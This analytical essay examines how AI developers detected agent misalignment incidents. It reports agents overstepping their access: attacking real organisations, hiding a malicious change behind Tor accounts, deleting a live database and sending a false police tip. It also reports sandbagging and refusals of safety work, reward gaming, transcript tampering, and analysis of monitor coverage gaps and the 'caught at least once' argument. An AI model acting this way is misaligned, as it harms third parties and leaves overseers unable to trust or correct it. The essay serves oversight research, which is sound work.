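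In the report that disclosed the tip, Anthropic also described a case in which a model submitted forms to another government website when it should have stopped before doing so. Anthropic attributes most of the behaviour described there to persistence, in which Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task. It says the incidents had minimal real-world impact. The limited impact may also help explain why they went unnoticed, because people outside the company had little reason to complain.

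### The UK AI Security Institute's test

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access and ran it without its usual cybersecurity safeguards. An account on ai.rud.is, apparently of the same incident, describes an agent that searched for a software project to attack and picked the wrong one. The agent created accounts through Tor, which hides a user's location, to get around sign-up checks. It then proposed a genuine bug fix with a malicious program hidden inside, and used a second account to make it look as if someone else had approved the change.

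The institute reported the incident on August 4, no more than about five weeks after it happened. It was better placed to notice the incident than someone monitoring ordinary traffic, because it was running the test to find out what the model would do. Anthropic's misconfigured evaluations had the same purpose, but neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew that the agents had left the exercise. The agents in those runs did the kind of hacking they had been assigned, so the results alone may not have shown that the targets were real.

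*What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), an analysis by the Institute for Security and Technology, groups the UK test with the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. It discusses whether developers need common standards for disclosing such events. A standard useful for studying detection would require developers to report when the action happened, when it was discovered, and how it was discovered. Published accounts of the incidents in the table often leave out at least one of these details.

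### Failures that leave damage, and failures that don't

People can discover a failure from the damage it causes, even when every monitor has missed it. When an agent whose actions weren't logged deleted a large number of jobs at Anthropic, the missing jobs were the only evidence. Without a transcript, the company couldn't trace how its monitoring had failed, although it could for Mythos Preview's deletions, which were logged.

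Customers can find out about damage even faster. eWeek's *Claude Wiped a Database in 9 Seconds After ‘Guessing Instead Of Verifying’* reports the account of Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, which makes software for rental businesses. Crane was using Cursor, a coding tool, with Claude Opus 4.6. The agent hit a credential mismatch while working in a test environment. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the company's live database and its backups. The deletion took nine seconds and affected businesses that relied on the software for bookings and payments. Crane didn't need a monitor to discover the failure, though a live one might have prevented it.

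Work that an agent leaves undone is much easier to overlook. According to Webull, Claude agents at Anthropic refused parts of a task, and the people running them didn't notice until a manual review three days later. If several agents share a long task and nobody reads their messages, a refusal may just make the final result look incomplete, even though refusals should be among the easier failures to spot because agents usually say they are refusing. An OpenAI researcher who spent days trying to get GPT-6 Astra to help with safety work had a similar problem, although that agent often didn't say it was holding back.

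### Failures caught early

In OpenAI's September training run, a person was reviewing the monitor's alert within 18 minutes of the breach. According to Business Today, the model had reached the internet by exploiting a mistake in how DNS, the system that translates website names into numerical addresses, was configured. The internal team had seen the same kind of failure in May, when agents in training also reached the internet without permission.

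OpenAI made at least two changes between the two incidents. It extended its monitors and gave people clearer instructions for responding to them. The September case can't show which change mattered more, but better monitoring alone might not have been enough, because OpenAI's earlier security tools had raised two correct alerts before the Hugging Face attack.

In February, while training Mythos Preview, Anthropic staff noticed that the model was addressing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even in tasks that mentioned no reviewer. The model had apparently learned this from training tasks that did have one. Staff also saw it adding excessive disclaimers to earn a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training and restarted from a version that hadn't yet learned either habit. The people watching the training run had a strong reason to look for cheating, because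 cheating in training can carry over into a model's later behaviour.

OpenAI also acted on what it saw during limited, monitored use of the long-task model mentioned at the start, which had disproved the unit distance conjecture in geometry. In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, Mowshowitz praises the company for taking the model offline and publishing a candid account, but he doubts that monitoring can be a lasting solution if a model keeps trying to get around its restrictions. Fixing each failure as it appears may leave the underlying tendency in place, and later models will probably be better at avoiding detection.

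### A gap in the records

Contractor traffic at Anthropic went eleven months without biological misuse filters. The concern was possible misuse by people, not misconduct by an agent, but the case shows how a monitoring fault can remove the evidence that would reveal it. The system had also stopped recording flags, so no ignored warnings accumulated for anyone to find. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* dates the public disclosure to August 14.

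The absence of flags could still have served as a warning. If the filters wrongly flagged just one harmless exchange in a million, 133 million exchanges would have produced about 133 flags, so an empty record was much more likely to mean a broken system than perfectly harmless traffic. But someone had to know how many flags to expect and compare that number with the record. A company could also send a known test case through each surface every day and raise an alarm if no flag appears. That would have exposed the fault within a day.

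Webull reports that Anthropic acknowledged concerns that similar gaps may exist elsewhere. The same fault could affect a misalignment monitor. Software problems at both OpenAI and Anthropic have kept traffic from reaching their monitors.

### Representative Casar's criticism

On August 10, Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, led a group of lawmakers in writing to Anthropic about the July incidents. The company replied two weeks later. In a second letter on September 2, Casar (2026) called the reply insufficient and said that Anthropic had neither released the logs nor fully answered most of the questions.

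Several of his questions concerned detection. He asked how many times in the past year an internally deployed model had acted outside its permitted environment, and whether the company had told anyone. He also asked whether anyone at Anthropic or Irregular had seen unexpected network traffic before July 23, and who was responsible for reviewing the logs. Anthropic had already conceded that both companies could have reviewed the logs more thoroughly.

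Casar also asked whether Anthropic could now affirm that there had been only three incidents. There had been a fourth, which the company found in August and made public in September.

His most serious criticism was that nothing in the reply suggested Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught the incidents. The evidence largely supports him about the systems running at the time. Seven runs attacked real organisations between January and July, and Anthropic knew about none of them until another company's announcement prompted it to look. "Ever" may be too strong, since Anthropic kept the transcripts and might have searched them later for another reason, but it has given no sign that it had planned such a search.

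Anthropic had assured the lawmakers that the safeguards on its released products would have prevented the behaviour. Casar objected that nobody outside the company could test this without the logs. Anthropic has since published the transcript of the Mythos 5 incident, so outsiders can examine the evidence for one of the attacks. Anthropic's replay showed that auto mode would have blocked few of the research model's actions, which suggests that Casar was right not to accept the general assurance without evidence.

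### How the routes compare

An AI monitor was the first to reveal only one of the eight incidents in the table, the September training run. That was also by far the fastest detection among the incidents with known dates. At OpenAI, the delay in detecting incidents fell from weeks to minutes when a monitor was running where the incident happened and someone was ready to respond. In most of the other cases, monitors weren't running or read only a small sample.

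Complaints from people outside the companies did little to bring these incidents to light. Hugging Face detected the attack on its systems within days but couldn't tell who was behind it. PyPI removed a malicious package without learning that an AI agent had written it. The Philadelphia police had the false tip in their records for 81 days before they knew what it was. These outsiders had some of the evidence but lacked the transcripts that would have explained it. If agents' messages and network requests carried a mark identifying the company running the agent, outsiders could report problems to that company.

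Chance also played a large part. Staff came across the transcripts of the January attack while gathering material for METR, not through the company's own search, and OpenAI discovered its agents' link to the Hugging Face intrusion while investigating a different one. A company can't plan such discoveries, but it can make them more likely by keeping records and giving more people reasons to read them.

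One company's disclosure can bring incidents at several others to light. Anthropic's search was quick and productive, but it depended on OpenAI's decision to publish. OpenAI announced its involvement one day after making the connection. If it had waited until its technical report was ready on August 26, Anthropic might have kept running misconfigured evaluations for another five weeks. Axios reports that Meta also disclosed, in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, that its models had hacked real systems during testing.

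However, this kind of search is narrow. Because OpenAI's models had reached the internet, Anthropic looked for models that had done the same. It wasn't looking for false police tips, and the agent that sent one had permission to use the web.

### Incidents missing from the list

A list of known incidents includes only those that somebody noticed. On July 20, 2026, such a list would have included none of Anthropic's four attacks, although at least two had happened months earlier. A reader that day might have concluded that Claude models had never broken into a real company. Nobody knows how many incidents today's list omits for the same reason.

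The average known delay is also likely to be shorter than the true average, because the slowest discoveries haven't happened yet. Suppose failures occur at a steady rate for 300 days, and half come to light immediately and half after 200 days. A list compiled on the last day includes all the quick discoveries, but only the slow ones that began in the first 100 days. Slow cases therefore make up half of all failures but only a quarter of the list. The list also omits any failures that nobody ever notices.

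Each route also favours certain kinds of failure. People notice when an agent deletes things because of the damage, and they can find agents that go online by searching for internet addresses. Either method is unlikely to catch an agent that deliberately gives its user a slightly worse answer. The incidents in the table are mostly intrusions and deletions, which may reflect what people can notice more than what agents most often do wrong.

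Companies decide which known incidents to publish. In September, OpenAI released six reports of concerning behaviour, which Engadget described in *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing*. In one, an agent had worked out an answer about the sizes of lakes and needed a web page to cite for it, so it uploaded the answer to the internet and cited that page. OpenAI said it had been publishing such reports less often than it would like, and adopted a new process to release them faster. Some incidents it knew about were presumably missing from public lists only because nobody had written them up.

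Of the 24 incidents in METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* that came from public sources, 21 were from Anthropic's system cards and three from an OpenAI blog post. These counts reflect which companies publish detailed accounts, so they can't show whose agents misbehave most. METR also included cases from its own evaluations, but only the ones it found most interesting. It had identified more than 100 solutions in which a model cheated, and thought there were probably other attempts to cheat that failed.

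The number of incidents reported over time is equally hard to interpret. Disclosures rose sharply in the summer of 2026, partly because companies had started looking. Anthropic's January and April attacks became public in July and September, so a chart by disclosure date would show a sudden increase, even though the incidents were spread over half a year.

Looking only at reported incidents can also make monitoring seem worse than it is, because when a live monitor blocks an action, there may be no incident to report. The monitor on Anthropic's main internal platform blocked roughly 21,000 actions in August, some of which might otherwise have appeared in the table. Nobody has published how many of those blocks prevented harm and how many stopped an agent from doing something its user wanted.

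## Whether scattered failures would add up to a warning

A company doesn't have to notice every failure if the ones it notices warn it about worse ones in time. This matters most for context-dependent misalignment, which tests before release can easily miss. The argument for expecting such a warning has five premises:

1. Context-dependent misalignment affects many separate episodes, because the circumstances that trigger it recur.
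2. The agents in those episodes don't coordinate to hide what they do.
3. Monitors or people therefore see some of the episodes.
4. Somebody recognises what they see as misalignment.
5. The company acts before the misalignment does serious harm.

The argument depends on all five being true. If each had an 80 percent chance of being true, given that the ones before it were, the chance that all five were true would be about 33 percent.

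### Anthropic's "caught at least once" argument

Anthropic published an early version of this argument in its April 2026 risk update for Mythos Preview. The company expected that a model that attacked once would probably attack again, and that offline monitoring would probably produce evidence of the attacks. An attack means an attempt at one of the company's listed routes to catastrophe, such as planting a back door in code. Anthropic acknowledged that the monitoring relied to a significant extent on the model not knowing where the monitoring was weak.

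The August Risk Report argues that a model would probably make several attempts at serious harm, many of them on monitored surfaces. It argues that Anthropic would probably detect at least one of these attempts and could then probably prevent a catastrophe. In Mowshowitz's summary, a model would have to think about such a plan so much to succeed even once that it would get caught at least once.

Anthropic limits this claim to reversible harm from internal use. It deals separately with irreversible threats, such as a model copying itself to computers outside the company. It also excludes diffuse sandbagging, in which a model does slightly worse than it could on many tasks. One limitation Anthropic lists is that some context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects.

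The argument also depends on the assumption that current models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", the ability to undermine oversight deliberately. If they had them, it would be little reassurance that nobody had seen a model scheming. Mowshowitz thinks the assumption is probably true for now, but points out that the evidence comes from evaluations, which a model with such abilities might recognise as tests.

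METR's reviewers, Jurkovic and colleagues, also considered the risk low in October, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, according to Diario TI. Both explanations support a low rating today, but limited capabilities protect a company only until it trains a better model, which may happen soon. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. Anthropic sets that threshold at a doubling of the pace of AI progress due to automation.

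In that case the company had defined its warning sign in advance, but METR, which had extensive access to private data, disagreed with the company about whether the models might have reached it. No company has published a comparable threshold for scattered failures.

### Whether a failure would happen more than once

Anthropic's April document supports the claim about repeated attacks with a calculation. Suppose a model has n good opportunities to attack and attacks on each with the same independent probability. Its chance of attacking exactly once is highest when that probability is 1/n, and even then it is only (1 − 1/n)ⁿ⁻¹, which approaches 37 percent as n grows. In the remaining cases, about 63 percent for large n, the model attacks either never or at least twice.

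That 63 percent combines the roughly 37 percent of cases in which the model never attacks with the 26 percent in which it attacks at least twice. So if it attacks at all, it has a 58 percent chance of attacking only once. A model that attacks is more likely than not to attack again only if the expected number of attacks is above about 1.3. With three expected attacks, the chance that it attacks again is 84 percent.

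Even after two attacks, the company might not notice either one. In the hypothetical deployment with full coverage, where it has a 36 percent chance of noticing each misaligned episode, it would have a 59 percent chance of noticing at least one of the two.

Real incidents give the premise some support. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same company in four runs, and Mythos 5 was usually willing to do severe harm in a simulation of its own incident, so a failure can happen often when the same circumstances recur. But Anthropic's other three incidents each involved a single run, so Anthropic had only one transcript of each to notice.

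Mowshowitz doubts that a more capable model would make many small attempts before a serious one. It might misbehave only when it is confident that nobody is testing it, or when it has enough power to gain a lot by misbehaving. He compares this with people who have one chance and much to lose, who wait until they are cornered or almost sure of success. Such a model would have a nearly clean record until its first serious attempt. Anthropic found no evidence in its four incidents that the models had goals beyond the assigned task, so those models probably weren't waiting for an opportunity.

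### Whether uncoordinated failures are easy to see

Anthropic also expects agents to struggle to spread a harmful plan. An agent in Claude Code could try to pass one on by editing code, sending internal messages or asking a user to post something, but monitors or employees read much of this text. If a large piece of information about a plan reached hundreds of agents over a few days, Anthropic expects at least one person would probably come across it.

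People at OpenAI came across the agents' message board in May, as Anthropic's argument predicts, but hundreds of agents still joined the attack on Hugging Face in July. The prediction assumed safeguards similar to Anthropic's, and OpenAI's misalignment monitors weren't running on those evaluations, so this was not a fair test of the whole prediction.

Anthropic's incidents fit the premise about coordination well. Each run involved one agent working alone, and Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence. The company still took up to seven months to notice the incidents, because an agent that hides nothing can go undetected if nobody reads its transcript.

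Agents can also escape notice in the same way without coordinating, because copies of a model behave alike. Reasoning like that in the Mythos 5 transcript could mislead a monitor in each of a hundred episodes.

### Whether people recognise what they see

In April, Anthropic reported that its offline monitoring pipeline had found several cases of dishonesty that nobody had detected by other means. But Mowshowitz asks how the company can be confident of noticing severe misalignment when it didn't notice Claude breaking into real systems until events at OpenAI prompted a search. The argument that scattered failures would add up to a warning depends on both good monitors and good coverage. The missed break-ins are stronger evidence of poor coverage than of poor monitors, since offline monitoring checked so little of that traffic.

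Anthropic was also slow to call its incidents misalignment. It told Congress in a letter that they were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", a position it later withdrew. Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, included the letter in a list of criticisms that Mowshowitz reproduces in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed that the company could have handled it better.

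People outside the companies disagree too. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* describes a cycle in which alarming reports about agents are soon followed by "debunkings" that blame poor programming or bad cyberhygiene. In the essay's view, the Hugging Face agents probably didn't act of their own volition, but the incident is still concerning because they violated instructions, hacked into databases and covered up cheating.

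A faulty setup and a misaligned agent can both contribute to the same incident. Someone who blames only the setup will fix the network but leave the agent reckless. The early-warning argument therefore only requires people to agree that the agents' conduct needs fixing as well as the network, even if they disagree about whether agents have intentions.

Minor failures are easier to overlook. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, it noted low-severity misaligned behaviour that the company's alignment assessment had missed, and suspected the assessment had missed more.

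Some misconduct also looks like an ordinary mistake. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues describe simulations in which agents covertly changed code or mislabelled transcripts to influence later events. Anyone who found one altered line or one wrong label would probably correct it without looking further. An agent that mislabelled transcripts while helping to sort a company's flags could also distort the counts that might have revealed a pattern.

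### Whether the warning comes in time

Anthropic's system cards had already described milder forms of the two problems behind its incidents, biased reasoning and recklessness. Claude Fable 5 had rationalised price-fixing in a business evaluation after calling it unethical, and Mythos Preview had searched for users' credentials through low-level access to running programs. Anthropic therefore doesn't regard the attacks as a new kind of failure. But it says its testing before release gave no warning of misalignment this severe, and that the incidents changed its view of how serious the consequences of known problems could be.

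A simple calculation shows when mild failures are likely to give an early warning. Suppose k mild failures occur for every severe one, in random order, and each mild one has a chance p of being noticed and recognised. Noticed mild failures are then kp times as common as severe failures, so the chance that a noticed mild failure comes first is

kp / (1 + kp)

The table uses the two values of p from the hypothetical deployment.

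| Mild failures for every severe one | 0.2% coverage (p = 0.00072) | Full coverage (p = 0.36) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.7% | 78% |
| 100 | 7% | 97% |
| 1,000 | 42% | 99.7% |

The full-coverage column assumes that people can read everything the filter keeps. Both columns assume that mild and severe failures have the same cause, so that fixing the cause of the mild ones also prevents the severe ones. For a model that waits for its best opportunity, k could be close to zero, and even full coverage would give little warning.

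The company also needs time to respond. If severe failures occur once a year on average and a repair takes two months, there is about a 15 percent chance of a severe failure before the repair is ready.

At Anthropic, staff who notice strange model behaviour report it on the company's internal chat, and others decide how much effort to spend investigating it. Staff may then undo the damage, search for similar actions, improve a monitor or change the model's training. In April, Anthropic said it hadn't evaluated how well these investigations work after deployment. It expected them to handle blatant misalignment, but not to reliably handle subtler cases that lacked clear evidence.

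Anthropic responded to the cybersecurity incidents by adding tests for the behaviours involved, and it cited the incidents when it raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Mowshowitz was inclined to rate the risk "medium". Axios reported that Anthropic had no plans to release Model 2, an internal model that appeared to be more powerful than Mythos, but wasn't slowing development broadly.

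Some employees think the companies do too little with what they know. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned and said that AI companies weren't being nearly careful enough, according to Mowshowitz's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*. He thought new rules wouldn't be enough without a change in culture. This is one person's judgement, but Robinson's job was to describe the evidence of risk, so he probably knew how the company responded to it.

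### Which failures the argument covers

| Kind of failure | Example | Would someone see it? | Would they recognise it? | Would they act in time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent and mild | Skipping a required code review | Almost certainly | Usually, if they know the rules | Only if they don't dismiss it as minor |
| Rare and severe | Breaking into a real company | Depends on coverage where it happens | Often, though they may blame the setup | Only if milder cases came first |
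| Similar to an ordinary mistake | Quietly doing less than the user asked | Probably, as poor work | Rarely from a single transcript | Unlikely without comparisons |

The argument is strongest for frequent, mild failures. The hypothetical deployment could have thousands of cases of severe monitor evasion a day, so even a few reviewers would soon see some. Those cases are severe by the standards of everyday coding, but most are mild compared with an attack on another company.

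The argument holds only partly for rare, severe failures. Monitors might detect one, but the harm may already be done, so a useful warning has to come from milder failures with the same cause. If these are few, or happen where the company monitors little, the severe failure may be the first one anyone notices.

The argument is weakest for failures that look like ordinary mistakes. Anthropic argues separately that diffuse sandbagging is unlikely to cause a catastrophe and could be caught. Mowshowitz agrees that people would probably catch conscious sandbagging over time, but not underperformance from a lack of motivation. People at OpenAI noticed GPT-6 Astra's underperformance on safety work only after a different model did the same work quickly.

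### How separate reports become a pattern

Someone who reads one strange transcript can't tell whether there are others like it, so companies need ways to combine cases. In one method, a model writes a short description of each flagged transcript, software groups similar descriptions, and people read examples from each group and track its growth.

Clustering flags can make limited review time much more effective. Suppose 100,000 flags fall into 500 groups, and one group contains 100 flags for a new kind of failure. At 50 flags a week, reviewers can read 500 in ten weeks. If they choose those 500 at random, they have a 39 percent chance of reading at least one from that group. If they instead choose one from each group, they are certain to read one about the new failure.

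Grouping summaries of agents' actions is useful only if the summaries are accurate. METR found that AI reviewers of the Hugging Face transcripts sometimes described malicious actions too charitably, and a company that grouped such summaries would put those actions with harmless ones. A sudden rise in one group may also be due to chance. If a company tests 500 groups every week, and the test wrongly signals a rise 1 percent of the time, it will get about five false signals a week.

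Clustering can't reveal failures that monitors never flag, such as Astra's underperformance. Comparing cases can, as OpenAI's paired tasks showed.

Customers' reports can also reveal a common problem that each business sees too few failures to recognise alone. If 2 percent of the roughly 100 businesses affected each week in the hypothetical deployment reported a failure, the developer would receive about two reports a week, or 100 a year. That is enough to show a pattern, provided that someone at the developer reads the reports together.

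Outside organisations can combine evidence from several companies. *AI Safety Assessment* (2026) summarises a pilot study in which METR analysed 44 misalignment incidents. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. METR concluded that in February and March 2026 their agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, in which agents run without authorisation, but not to make them highly robust. No single incident could have supported a conclusion about the whole industry. METR (2026) considers regular assessments of a whole company much more promising than assessments of one model at release. Regular company-wide assessments would also suit scattered failures better, because such failures can continue from one model to the next.

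Companies could combine their reports more easily if they classified failures the same way. According to Diario TI, Google DeepMind's monitoring plan borrows from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of techniques that human attackers use. With a similar catalogue for agents' misconduct, two companies that had each seen three cases of the same kind of misconduct could learn that there had been six in total.

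Public records are less complete. The OECD, an international organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that sorts news about AI into incidents, which have caused harm, and hazards, which could. The monitor can't include failures that nobody publicised, and its accuracy depends on its summaries. The AI-generated summary in one OECD entry, *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report* (2026), attributes Anthropic's decision not to release Model 2 to concerns about misalignment and cybersecurity, whereas Mowshowitz treats danger as one of several possible reasons.

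### What the law requires companies to report

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. The law counts four kinds of event:

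- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The law defines such a risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
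- A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to elicit such behaviour.

Only the deception clause covers events in which nobody has been harmed yet, and it excludes most of the failures that could serve as early warnings. An agent that skips a code review and misleads its user has not deceived the model's developer, unless the user works for that developer. Even then, one skipped review would hardly show a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

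Most of the known incidents probably fall outside the definition too. None is known to have killed or injured anyone, and Anthropic found no attempt by Claude to conceal its attacks. The Hugging Face attack is more likely to qualify because some of the agents tampered with their own transcripts, but someone would still have to decide that the tampering showed a materially higher catastrophic risk.

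New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, sets a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours, instead of 15 days, for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. It also applies only to critical safety incidents. A shorter deadline helps once a company knows about an incident, but neither law can make it report one it hasn't noticed. Anthropic took 72 days to discover its agent's false police tip, so the shorter deadline would have made little difference even if the laws covered such a case.

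Requiring companies to report every minor failure would not work, because one large deployment could produce thousands of reports a day. Regular counts by type and severity would be more useful. California's SB 53 already requires large developers to send state officials summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, normally every three months. These summaries could include failure counts, but the law doesn't require them to. For now, outsiders depend mainly on what companies choose to publish. Anthropic says it is setting up a regular process for publishing what it learns about its models' behaviour, with clear criteria for what it reports and when.

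### When one disclosure is enough, and when it changes little

It may take only one company noticing a fault and publishing it to produce a warning. OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to find three incidents of its own within days. Suppose five companies' models share a fault, and each company independently has a 20 percent chance of recognising it in a given month. The chance that at least one does so that month is 67 percent.

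This helps only if the company that recognises the fault tells the others promptly. OpenAI announced its role in the Hugging Face attack within a day, but took more than two months to publish its account of Astra's underperformance. The other companies must also be able to search for the fault. A text search can find internet addresses in millions of transcripts, but it can't identify cases where an agent didn't try hard enough.

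People can also get used to warnings. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the "normalisation of deviance" in a study of the Challenger space shuttle disaster. NASA had seen hot gas damage the seals in the shuttle's booster rockets on earlier flights, and came to treat the damage as acceptable because those flights returned safely. AI companies could do the same, since agents often work around restrictions without doing much harm.

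This is also Mowshowitz's main objection to the "caught at least once" argument. For one detection to prevent a catastrophe, people would have to see that it was different from the kinds of misalignment they already detect and tolerate. If most flags are misunderstandings or overeagerness, as at Google DeepMind, reviewers may explain a serious one the same way.

A company could guard against this by deciding in advance how many failures of a given kind would make it pause a deployment or retrain a model. Mowshowitz favours such commitments but expects companies to change a threshold, or find a way to ignore it, if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. The temptation would be especially strong with a threshold for minor failures, because each one seems harmless on its own.
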